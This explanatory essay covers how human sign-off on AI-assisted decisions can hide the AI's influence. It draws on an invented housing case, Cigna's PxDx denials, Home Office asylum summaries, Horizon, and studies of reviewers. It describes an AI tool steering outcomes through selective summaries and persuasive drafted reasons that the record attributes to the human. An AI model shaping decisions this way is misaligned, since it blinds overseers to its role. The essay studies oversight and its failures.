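# Human sign-off on AI-assisted decisions: how approval can hide the AI's influence, and how to trace it

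## What a signature on an AI-assisted decision shows and what it hides

Human sign-off on an AI-assisted decision is a person's approval of an outcome that an AI system helped to prepare. The system may have summarised a case file, scored an applicant, recommended an answer and written the explanation. The reviewer is the person who approves the outcome, whatever their job title. Upstream influence is everything the AI did to shape the decision before that approval.

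Governments rely heavily on human sign-off to keep automated systems in check. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that by 2023 more than forty government policies in the United States required some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. But an approval looks the same in the record however the reviewer reached it. Sign-off can therefore make a decision that an AI largely shaped look wholly human, an effect called laundering whether or not anyone intends it. The same signature can also mark a careful judgment by someone who used good advice well.

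### A refusal of priority housing

Suppose a council buys an AI casework tool from a software company. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, and the company is the provider, which built it. A father of two applies for priority housing, and his file runs to 64 pages. The tool summarises the file in one page, gives him 46 points when he needs 50 for the priority band, recommends refusal and drafts the letter. A housing officer signs, and the letter goes out under her name.

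The case is invented but plausible. Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026) reported that Homeless Link, an English homelessness charity, had won a grant to develop AI for homelessness case management, with three organisations piloting it. The project's headline aim is to reduce administrative work, and the score and the drafted refusal are invented.

The tool first influences the decision by selecting which facts go into the summary. On page 47 of a 64-page file, a health visitor writes that damp in the bedroom is making the younger child's asthma worse. The summary reduces this to "younger child has asthma, takes medication". The final file still holds every page, so an auditor who opens it a year later will find the health visitor's letter and naturally assume that the officer considered it. Unless the council stores the summary as a separate document, there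 will be no record of what the tool selected.

The council's policy allows three outcomes: priority, the ordinary waiting list, or temporary priority while a medical assessor reports. The provider built the screen around the score, so it offers only the first two. The final file records the outcome as "refused" but doesn't show that the third option was missing from the screen.

The council's software settings determine whether the recommendation is saved in the file. In this case the file holds the outcome and the officer's user name but no score. Even a stored score of 46 would not show whether the officer saw it before or after she formed a view.

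The reasons drafted by the tool mislead a later reader most. The letter is in the first person: "I have considered the medical evidence and am satisfied that your present home is suitable." The officer corrects the spelling of the applicant's surname and leaves the rest. People ordinarily treat written reasons as the best evidence of how a decision-maker thought, but these reasons are evidence of what the tool generated and the officer left in.

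*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by its causal role. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. On this account a mandatory sign-off is always a gate, however routine it has become. The officer's signature therefore shows that she was causally necessary to the refusal and did not stop it when she could have. Baum and Laux add that a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judgment, is not overseeing anything. The signature does not show what she knew or what she would have decided without the tool.

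### Three ways to the same signature

The officer may have had forty cases that day, glanced at the score and signed without reviewing the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case human approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. The record looks normal because the software enters the same name in the same field whether the officer clicks after eight seconds or after an hour.

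Or she may make a framed judgment. She reads the summary slowly, checks the score against the policy, and concludes that a child whose asthma responds to medication does not meet the medical test. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is mainly about people who make life choices with AI help, but part of its argument also applies to the officer. It argues that a system often has authority before any final decision because it helps define what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost and opportunity as an eligibility threshold. The officer decides whether 46 points and treated asthma warrant priority, but she is never asked whether this flat is making a child ill. She can truthfully say she reviewed the case, although she reviewed only what the AI selected.

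A clerk's summary could mislead her in the same way, and offices relied on such summaries long before AI. But a clerk can initial the summary, and a colleague can then ask the clerk why it doesn't mention the damp.

The hardest pattern to see is the adopted reason. The officer reads the whole file, including the evidence of damp, and leans towards granting priority. Then she reads the tool's draft, which argues that damp is a matter for the repairs team and that moving the family would only pass the flat to another one. By the time she signs, she believes this argument and would defend it to the applicant. She is sincere, and her change of mind may not be a mistake, since a reviewer should be open to a good argument. But the record doesn't show that the argument came from the tool, or that it turned a likely grant into a refusal. Anthropic has run a trial with expert analysts on how often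 experienced people shift in this way.

Baum and Laux distinguish complementary from hybrid configurations, which helps up to a point. In a complementary configuration, the human could in principle have formed the same judgment independently. In a hybrid one, the judgment could not have had the same content without the system. Their example of a hybrid is an intensive-care clinician who has absorbed the warning system's way of assessing risk so thoroughly that it shapes the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, even when the clinician overrides an alert. By that test the housing officer's judgment is complementary, because she could have thought of the repairs argument herself. But to trace a decision, we need to know whether she *would* have, because the tool can change the result even when the person could have reached the same judgment without it.

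She may also read everything, decide to refuse, and only then find that the tool agrees. Her signature would be the same, so the record doesn't show whether laundering took place.

The patterns call for different remedies. More time per case would help prevent empty approval, but it does little to prevent a framed judgment if the officer spends that time on the summary. Requiring her to write down her reasons does little to prevent an adopted reason, because she will give the tool's argument in good faith.

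### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for the difference between signing and deciding long before current AI systems. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders formally control the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The cause is unequal information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will refrain if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

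In their model a principal holds formal authority and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability $E$, at a cost $g_P(E)$ that climbs ever more steeply. The agent learns it with probability $e$. The principal's best project is worth $B$ to her, and the agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. When she is informed she picks her own favourite. When she is not, and the agent is, she approves the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is

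$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

and the agent has real authority in a share $(1-E)e$ of cases.

Here the housing officer is the principal and the tool is the agent. If the tool is always well informed ($e = 1$) and she properly investigates one file in ten, the tool's recommendation settles 90% of cases, though she signs all of them. Moving from never investigating to always investigating would gain her $(1 - e\alpha)B$, before accounting for her time. If the tool's aims match hers closely, with $\alpha = 0.9$, that gain is a tenth of $B$; with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is half. So the better the tool, the less a busy reviewer gains from investigating, and rubber-stamping can be sensible as well as lazy. Overload also encourages rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal with formal authority over too many activities loses effective control and endorses many proposals that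 are worse than what she would have chosen.

The model fits the housing case imperfectly. An uninformed agent in the model admits ignorance and recommends nothing, whereas the housing tool scores every file, however little information it contains, so the officer cannot tell from the recommendation whether it had any basis. The agent in the model also has interests of its own, such as career prospects or an easier job. The scoring tool has no such interests, but somebody set the threshold at 50, perhaps to keep the priority list short, and that person holds some of the real authority.

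A more serious limitation is that a principal who investigates in this model learns everything. Aghion and Tirole consider a version in which she starts from the agent's report, and they find essentially the same results. But in a framed judgment, the problem is precisely that the person starts from the report. The model therefore hardly explains framed judgment, although it explains empty approval very well.

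### Agency laundering

Aghion and Tirole treat rubber-stamping as a question of efficiency, while Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, treat a related practice as a moral wrong. In their opening example, which involves no computer, a university department chair wants to abolish "phlogiston studies". She has the authority to do it herself, but to avoid angering the phlogistologists, she hands the curriculum to a committee whose members she knows will abolish the subject. When the phlogistologists complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision.

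On their definition, an agent launders her agency when five things hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some domain.
2. She ensures that some other process, person or entity has a causal part in what happens there.
3. She ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what it does.
4. She thereby obscures the extent of her own causal role.
5. As a result she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

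The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who sets up a committee because she believes in democratic governance may meet the first four conditions, even if she can foresee the vote. But she owes her colleagues only an account of why she delegated, and she can give it truthfully.

In most of the technological cases that Rubel and colleagues discuss, people hide behind a machine. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based on a proprietary scoring system that the teachers could not audit, and told them they were ineffective. In the housing case, a person's involvement hides the tool's role instead. Rubel and colleagues touch on this reversal once, when discussing Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a "high risk" score from a tool named COMPAS. The judge referred to the score but said that other factors independently supported the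 sentence. They note that the judge may have been confabulating, fitting his own reasons to an answer the tool had already produced. If so, the court's stated reasons would obscure the tool's causal role.

They mention the possibility only in passing, and conclude that the case was not agency laundering because the Wisconsin Supreme Court required trial courts to support any use of such scores with independent factors, which placed responsibility on the judge. For someone trying to trace a decision, the passing remark matters more than the conclusion, because a rule that requires independent reasons will produce them on paper whether or not they influenced the decision. Baum and Laux use a judge with a risk score as their model of two separate lines of thought that meet only at the point of decision. That may be how it usually happens, but a written judgment cannot confirm it. COMPAS supplied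 only a risk profile, and written reasons are even easier to produce when the tool drafts them too.

The definition can stretch to cover the housing refusal, since condition 2 allows the intermediary to be a person. The council is responsible for allocating homes. It places an officer in the chain and credits her with independent judgment, which draws attention away from its own choice of tool and threshold. If it then answers every complaint with "the officer decided", all five conditions appear to hold.

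For tracing decisions, laundering should be understood more broadly than this, as an effect on the record that no one need have intended. The council may have added sign-off in good faith, the provider may have thought a one-page summary would help busy staff, and the officer may believe every word of her letter, but the record will still look wholly human. Rubel and colleagues allow for something similar. They think inadvertent laundering is compatible with their definition, though they say its moral importance needs more thought. Under the broader definition, an investigator can establish laundering without proving a motive, but establishing it does not show that anyone did wrong.

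### What the person is there to do

Whether the officer's review failed depends on what the council wanted from it, and organisations seldom say this explicitly. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, criticise policymakers for putting a human into an algorithmic process without naming the job, and list nine jobs the human might have. The last column of the table applies each job to the housing officer.

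| Role | Purpose | The housing officer in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit the output to the individual, counter bias | Notices that the summary omits the damp |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Suspends the tool when it starts refusing everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains the refusal in terms she can defend |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Hears the applicant's own account |
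| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or censure | Answers for the refusal if it proves wrong |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something | Lets the council state that a human checks each case |
| Friction | Slow the process | Limits how many refusals go out in a day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeps her post |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Passes the result to the applicant |

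One person can hold several of these at once, and some have nothing to do with accuracy.

Human reviewers can do real good by correcting an AI system's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS that for a time accused claimants with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. That error rate is still far too high, and the reviewers may not account for all of the difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

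Crootof and colleagues write that a human might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An officer who is there to catch errors therefore needs the full file, a manageable caseload and freedom to override. If she is there to carry liability, the organisation needs only her name and a traceable signature. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call a person in this second role a "liability sponge". If the blame she takes also protects the system and its makers, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A council's process chart would show either role as a box marked "human review", so an officer equipped only to take the blame can appear in the record as the person who checked.

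A visible human may also make a decision easier to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI involvement rose. They infer that a human in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate even if that person's justification is inaccurate. The effect may be modest. In the same study, perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether the data had been gathered specifically for that decision or aggregated by a third party.

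Organisations still have a reason to advertise their reviewers. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this practice to greenwashing, because writers and vendors mention a human to show a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They also object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, sensors inform a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery, and a supervisor can join this loop. A housing decision has no such return path. The phrase also blurs two meanings, since keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information without expecting action, while a control loop exists to produce action.

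Wilson and colleagues support this with a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. This is a demanding benchmark, because a pair can do worse than its stronger member and still do better than the unaided officer. The finding is evidence against the idea that adding a human automatically makes a system safer, but it leaves open whether AI advice helps the human who receives it.

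They suggest asking, for any such claim, what effect the human has on decisions and what the evidence for it is. If the human has no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. This conclusion seems hasty. A reviewer with a good tool should seldom need to change anything, and Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening is valuable in itself, because the watcher would have stopped a defective output. So a council that advertises human review of every refusal may be providing real review even if its officers almost never overturn one. To support the claim, it would need evidence that they would stop a bad refusal.

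## Testing whether the reviewer could have disagreed

Five checks show whether a reviewer would have stopped a bad decision. Did she have time to look at the case? Could she see evidence that the AI had not selected? Did she know enough to recognise an error? Did she have the authority to refuse? What personal consequences would she have faced for refusing? The order matters because an early failure usually makes the later checks irrelevant, as when a reviewer has the expertise to spot an error but no time to open the file.

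Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by three researchers who set similar conditions for clinicians. Their list leaves out the personal consequences of disagreeing, which can keep a reviewer from objecting even when all the other conditions are met. Regulators mostly ask for the approval itself. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

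### Time per case

The time a reviewer spends on each decision is the easiest thing to check, because software usually logs it. In the best-known example, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares each billed test with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts that test, and flags mismatches. Doctors then sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

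At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Doctors could still have reviewed a few files carefully and denied thousands of others instantly, but the total time limits how many careful reviews there could have been. If a careful review takes two minutes, 100 hours is enough for 3,000 of them, or 1% of the denials, even if every other denial took no time. At five minutes per review, the limit is 1,200, or 0.4%. An investigator can do the same calculation for any office from the total hours and the number of cases, without knowing how the reviewers divided their time.

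Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Cigna's further defence that the review happens only after treatment, that most patients face no additional costs when a claim is denied, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx does sound closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model, but this makes little difference for sign-off, because a doctor is still approving an outcome that software prepared.

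A short review time doesn't necessarily mean that no medical judgment was involved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that manually reviewing each one would be an "administrative hassle". On this view, the medical judgment went into the list. A fast signature is defensible if the rule is sound and the case contains nothing that the rule ignores, but a doctor can't check that in 1.2 seconds. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the denials were right.

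A time log can rule out a real review, but it can't establish that one took place, even when the review time is long. A case can stay open on the screen through lunch, and a housing officer can spend an hour on a one-page summary.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors properly reviewed these claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge held that the plan's plain language ruled out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a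 request cannot oversee the algorithm, but at that stage the court had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

The same order dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It also ended three plaintiffs' remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never handled their cases and they had no evidence to rebut it. Cigna (2025) then filed an answer denying every allegation it did not expressly admit. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to finish their written arguments on class certification in March 2027, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

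### Evidence the AI did not select

Even an hour per case helps a reviewer little if everything on the screen came from the tool. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has trialled a tool that can put asylum officials in this position. Asylum seekers give their accounts in long interviews, often through an interpreter, and an official later uses the transcript to help decide the claim. The tool uses a large language model to summarise that transcript. The official still makes and signs the decision.

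The Home Office's own evaluation, published in 2025, found that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office sensibly removed those from the pilot, so officials had no chance to catch their errors. The 9% figure therefore measures the quality of the tool and doesn't show how well officials reviewed its summaries.

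A bad summary could decide a claim, as in this invented example. A man gives two different dates for his arrest. Forty questions later, he explains that the first was the date of the warrant. The summary includes both dates but omits the explanation, so his coherent account looks contradictory. The official concludes that he is not credible and refuses the claim. She has read carefully and exercised judgment, but she judged an incomplete account. The 23 minutes she saved may include the time she would have spent reading his explanation.

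References to the transcript are only a partial safeguard, because an official can use them to confirm that a sentence in the summary is accurate but not to find a passage that the summary omits.

The usual evidence for this check is a log showing which documents the reviewer opened and whether she opened them before or after reading the summary. If she never opened the transcript, the check fails. If she did, the log is less informative, because she may have read only the passages the summary cited. A stronger test is to give a second official the full transcript without the summary and compare the two decisions across a sample of cases. Officials also disagree when both work from the transcript, so some cases should go to two officials who both read all of it, to provide a baseline.

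### Competence to spot an error

A reviewer with plenty of time and the whole file may still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, suggests that the qualifications organisations usually cite are weak proof of competence.

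*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a study in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then made it less reliable in steps. It was right 90% of the time, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

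Neely stresses that the physicians did not reliably override the AI. That is fair, but they did reject most of its bad advice. The AI was wrong in every case in the last block, so the 58% of answers that were correct were all overrides. The physicians still got roughly two cases in five wrong, which makes their review a poor safety check, though probably better than approval without review. If the task offered only two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%. Some physicians also seem to have overridden the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had failed, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on its staff to report a failing tool.

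The researchers asked one group of physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI. It did not improve performance, and in the final block this group scored 52%, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that the technique does harm, but the result doesn't support treating it as a fix. One possible explanation is that forming a view first helps only if the reviewer can form a good one, and that the mismatched cues made this difficult.

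The trial tested only one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. This last limitation may make the result more worrying, because a gradual decline is presumably harder to notice than a sudden one.

An earlier experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found a similar weakness in people with no special expertise. In 2021, the researchers asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict from short profiles how other people had done in a maths test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova had matched the two sources to give almost identical estimates, and told the students that both performed equally well on average.

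When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the algorithm. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. This loss was not statistically significant for predictions that followed the algorithm's advice, so the evidence that a human monitor lowers an algorithm's accuracy is weaker than the headline result suggests. More troubling, students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did. Like many real reviewers, they had only a short profile to go on, so they may have been unable to tell which estimates were far off.

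### Seeded errors and override rates

Neither study shows how the reviewers in a particular office would perform. Neely suggests measuring how often they catch seeded errors, which are recommendations that the tester knows to be wrong and has placed among real ones.

Suppose a reviewer sees 30 seeded errors and approves all 30. Her true catch rate, $c$, might not be zero, because she may have had an unlucky run. If she catches each error independently with probability $c$, the chance that she misses all 30 is $(1-c)^{30}$. The 95% upper bound is the catch rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

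$$(1-c)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

If a reviewer misses all 30 seeded errors, her true catch rate is very unlikely to be above about 10%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of errors and gives almost the same answer (3/30 = 10%). With only five seeded errors, all missed, the bound is 45%, which is nearly useless. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 seeded errors, all missed.

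Thirty errors are enough to show that a reviewer catches almost nothing, but too few to rank competent reviewers. Someone who catches 15 of the 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Spreading the errors across a team weakens the test for each member. If ten officers are each given three errors and miss them all, the office's average catch rate is probably below 10%, but any one officer's could still be as high as 63%.

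The test can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the seeded errors are obvious or the reviewers know a test is coming. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every seeded error, so the tester must also count how many correct recommendations she rejects. Someone has to withdraw the seeded cases before a wrong decision reaches a real applicant.

Many organisations instead watch the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the AI's recommendation. This is cheap, but it mixes three quantities. If the tool is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors, and she mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of the good recommendations, then the override rate is

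$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Very different offices can therefore report the same figure. All three in the table, which are invented, have an override rate of 2%.

| Office | Tool's error rate ($e$) | Errors caught ($c$) | Good advice rejected ($f$) | Errors approved, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, excellent review | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor tool, weak review | 10% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
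| Poor tool, random overrides | 10% | 2% | 2% | 9.8% |

A manager who sees only a 2% override rate cannot tell the best office from the worst. The rate becomes informative once someone has independently measured the tool's error rate. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer approves 1,000 cases in a row, she has missed about 50 real errors. By the rule of three, she probably catches fewer than 6% of errors. This estimate doesn't require planting errors in her caseload.

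### Authority to refuse

Some reviewers can see that an output is wrong but have no way to reject it. The UK Post Office scandal shows how much harm this can cause. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a non-AI accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, into its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, had to account for their cash and stock against Horizon's figures.

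From 2005, sub-postmasters confirmed their accounts in a branch trading statement at the end of each trading period of four or five weeks. If Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed a shortfall, the sub-postmaster could pay it from her own money or choose to "settle centrally", which in practice meant accepting it as a debt to the Post Office. The screen had no option for disputing the figure. She could ring a helpline, but she still had to complete the statement to move into the next trading period and keep the branch running, so her confirmation was not evidence that she agreed with the figures.

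The Post Office still treated a signature as agreement. It argued in court that sub-postmasters who had signed a statement had to prove it wrong. Prosecutors also charged people with false accounting for confirming that cash was in the branch when it wasn't. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors dropped a charge of theft. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

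In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave two judgments in *Bates v Post Office* that undid much of this. In the first, he rejected the argument that sub-postmasters bore the burden of disproving the statements they had signed. In the second, he found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed Hamilton's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

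Horizon passes some of the earlier checks, since many sub-postmasters had time, could count their own cash and knew that something was wrong. But they could not see enough of the system's underlying data to show why, and the form gave them no way to record a disagreement.

A written policy is the usual evidence that a reviewer had the authority to disagree, but it misleads when the software doesn't match it, as when the housing officer's screen left out temporary priority. An investigator can settle the question by trying to refuse a test case on the real system and noting every extra screen, form and supervisor's approval required. Past refusals are also good evidence if they stood. If a manager quietly reversed a refusal afterward, the reviewer was able to object, but someone else held the authority.

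### What refusing costs

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, had the authority to approve or reject payment for surgery and life-saving drugs. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that she reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Her position was much like that of someone who checks an AI tool's output, although her cases came from people.

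Day said the files increasingly contained mistakes, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, the nurse had listed the mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which avoided an almost certain denial. She read medical studies and patients' records before deciding, and cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. In late 2020, she said, her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. According to Newser, Day retired in 2022 after Cigna had put her on a performance improvement programme, and the company describes her as a "disgruntled" former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials.

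By her account, she would pass the first four checks only because she took more time than her employer wanted. The pressure would therefore be hard to see in the record of any single case. Her colleagues' fast denials would look the same whether they agreed with the nurses or were protecting their jobs.

The risk of blame can also discourage a reviewer from disagreeing, and the AI's recommendation can itself change that risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions using a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40%, an effect Albright separates from that of the risk prediction itself. The suggested explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can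 point out that the algorithm recommended release.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a judge releases a defendant when

$$p\,C < D$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious new offence, $C$ is what that offence would cost the judge in blame, and $D$ is what the judge loses by detaining someone needlessly. With $C = 10$ and $D = 2$, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame, so that $C = 5$, the threshold rises to 40%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 40% now go free, although the judge has learned nothing new about them. (The numbers are invented.)

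The change may well be an improvement, since a judge who fears headlines probably detains too many people. But it means a reviewer can be competent, well informed and formally free to disagree, and still follow the tool because disagreeing has become riskier for her. The tool can also make release riskier, since a judge who releases someone against a strict recommendation would have a hard time explaining a later crime.

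To assess what reviewers risked by overriding the tool, an investigator needs their targets, scorecards and appraisals, and above all the later careers of those who overrode it most often. An absence of reprisals proves little, because staff who expect to be punished for overriding the tool may never do it. Even a little extra work can discourage disagreement. If the housing officer can refuse priority with one click but must write a page to grant it against a score of 46, the extra work over forty cases a day will push her towards refusal. Requiring reasons only for overrides produces a fuller record, but it also makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing.

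### Whether audits can repair oversight

Reviewers fail these checks often enough that some researchers would stop relying on human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world and finds two flaws. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work gives governments a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame onto low-level staff.

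Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had won approval.

One possible way to repair oversight is to monitor override rates by reviewer and over time, and investigate when a rate suddenly falls or when one officer never disagrees. Organisations can also have someone decide a random sample of approved cases again from the full file, without seeing the AI's output. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) bases a legal proposal, "deference to audit", on a similar idea. Courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards, instead of deferring to the agency's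 expertise. Caputo argues that this could work better than policing individual officials, because correcting an algorithm improves every case it handles, while correcting one of thousands of human adjudicators does little for the system.

Override monitoring is good at detecting change, but as the three invented offices show, it can't establish whether a steady override rate is healthy. Random audits can establish this. Suppose auditors re-decide 200 approved cases and find six wrong, or 3%. If a seeded test has shown that reviewers catch about a quarter of errors, the tool must be wrong in roughly 4% of cases. The organisation then knows how much the human review contributes, and whether improving the tool or the review would help more.

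But a sample of 200 from 10,000 cases leaves 98% of the people without a second look. If the summary omitted the damp from a father's file, the audit will probably help future applicants but not him. Auditors also need a reliable right answer to compare with, which is easier to find for a billing code than for an asylum claim. Caputo's argument is mainly about correcting the tool, and it gives little reason to think that the person who signs will get better at catching errors.

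The reply is also closer to Green's position than it may seem. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. Audits and override monitoring fall outside that definition and are much closer to the institutional oversight that Green recommends. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Green wants the evidence before an agency adopts the tool, while audits produce it afterwards, when some people have already received wrong decisions.

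Green's first claim looks too sweeping to apply to any particular office. The physicians in the heart-sound trial rejected more than half of the bad advice in the final block, and human review seems to have reduced wrongful fraud accusations in Michigan. Reviewers' performance varies a great deal with the task and setting, which is a reason to test each review before launch and keep auditing it afterwards. If an agency's reviewers approved all 30 seeded errors in a pilot, the agency would have no evidence that its oversight works, and under Green's proposal it could not adopt the tool.

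## Measuring how far the AI moved the decision

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the AI's recommendation, doesn't show how many decisions the AI changed. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the tool is making a housing officer's decisions just because she agreed with it in 95% of her cases. If she would have reached the same answer in 90% of cases by herself, the tool changed only about 50 decisions per 1,000. If a colleague agreed with it in 60% of his cases but would have done so in only 20% unaided, the tool changed about 400 per 1,000, even though his agreement rate is lower.

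The calculation requires an estimate of how often officers would have made the recommended decision without seeing the advice, which case files don't record. Nobody can observe this for a single case, because the officer either saw the recommendation or didn't. An investigator can estimate it across many cases by varying the advice at random. Without randomization, agreement is hard to interpret, because a competent tool recommends refusal mostly in weak cases, which officers would tend to refuse anyway. Random variation is unrelated to the merits of the cases, so if decisions change with it, the advice must have influenced them.

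### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating what effect something had) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. They were testing what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption about expert work with an AI agent, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the important decisions.

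The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity. About 40% of members had enrolled, and the analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate, each of which could move the result by several percentage points. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), describes the set-up in detail.

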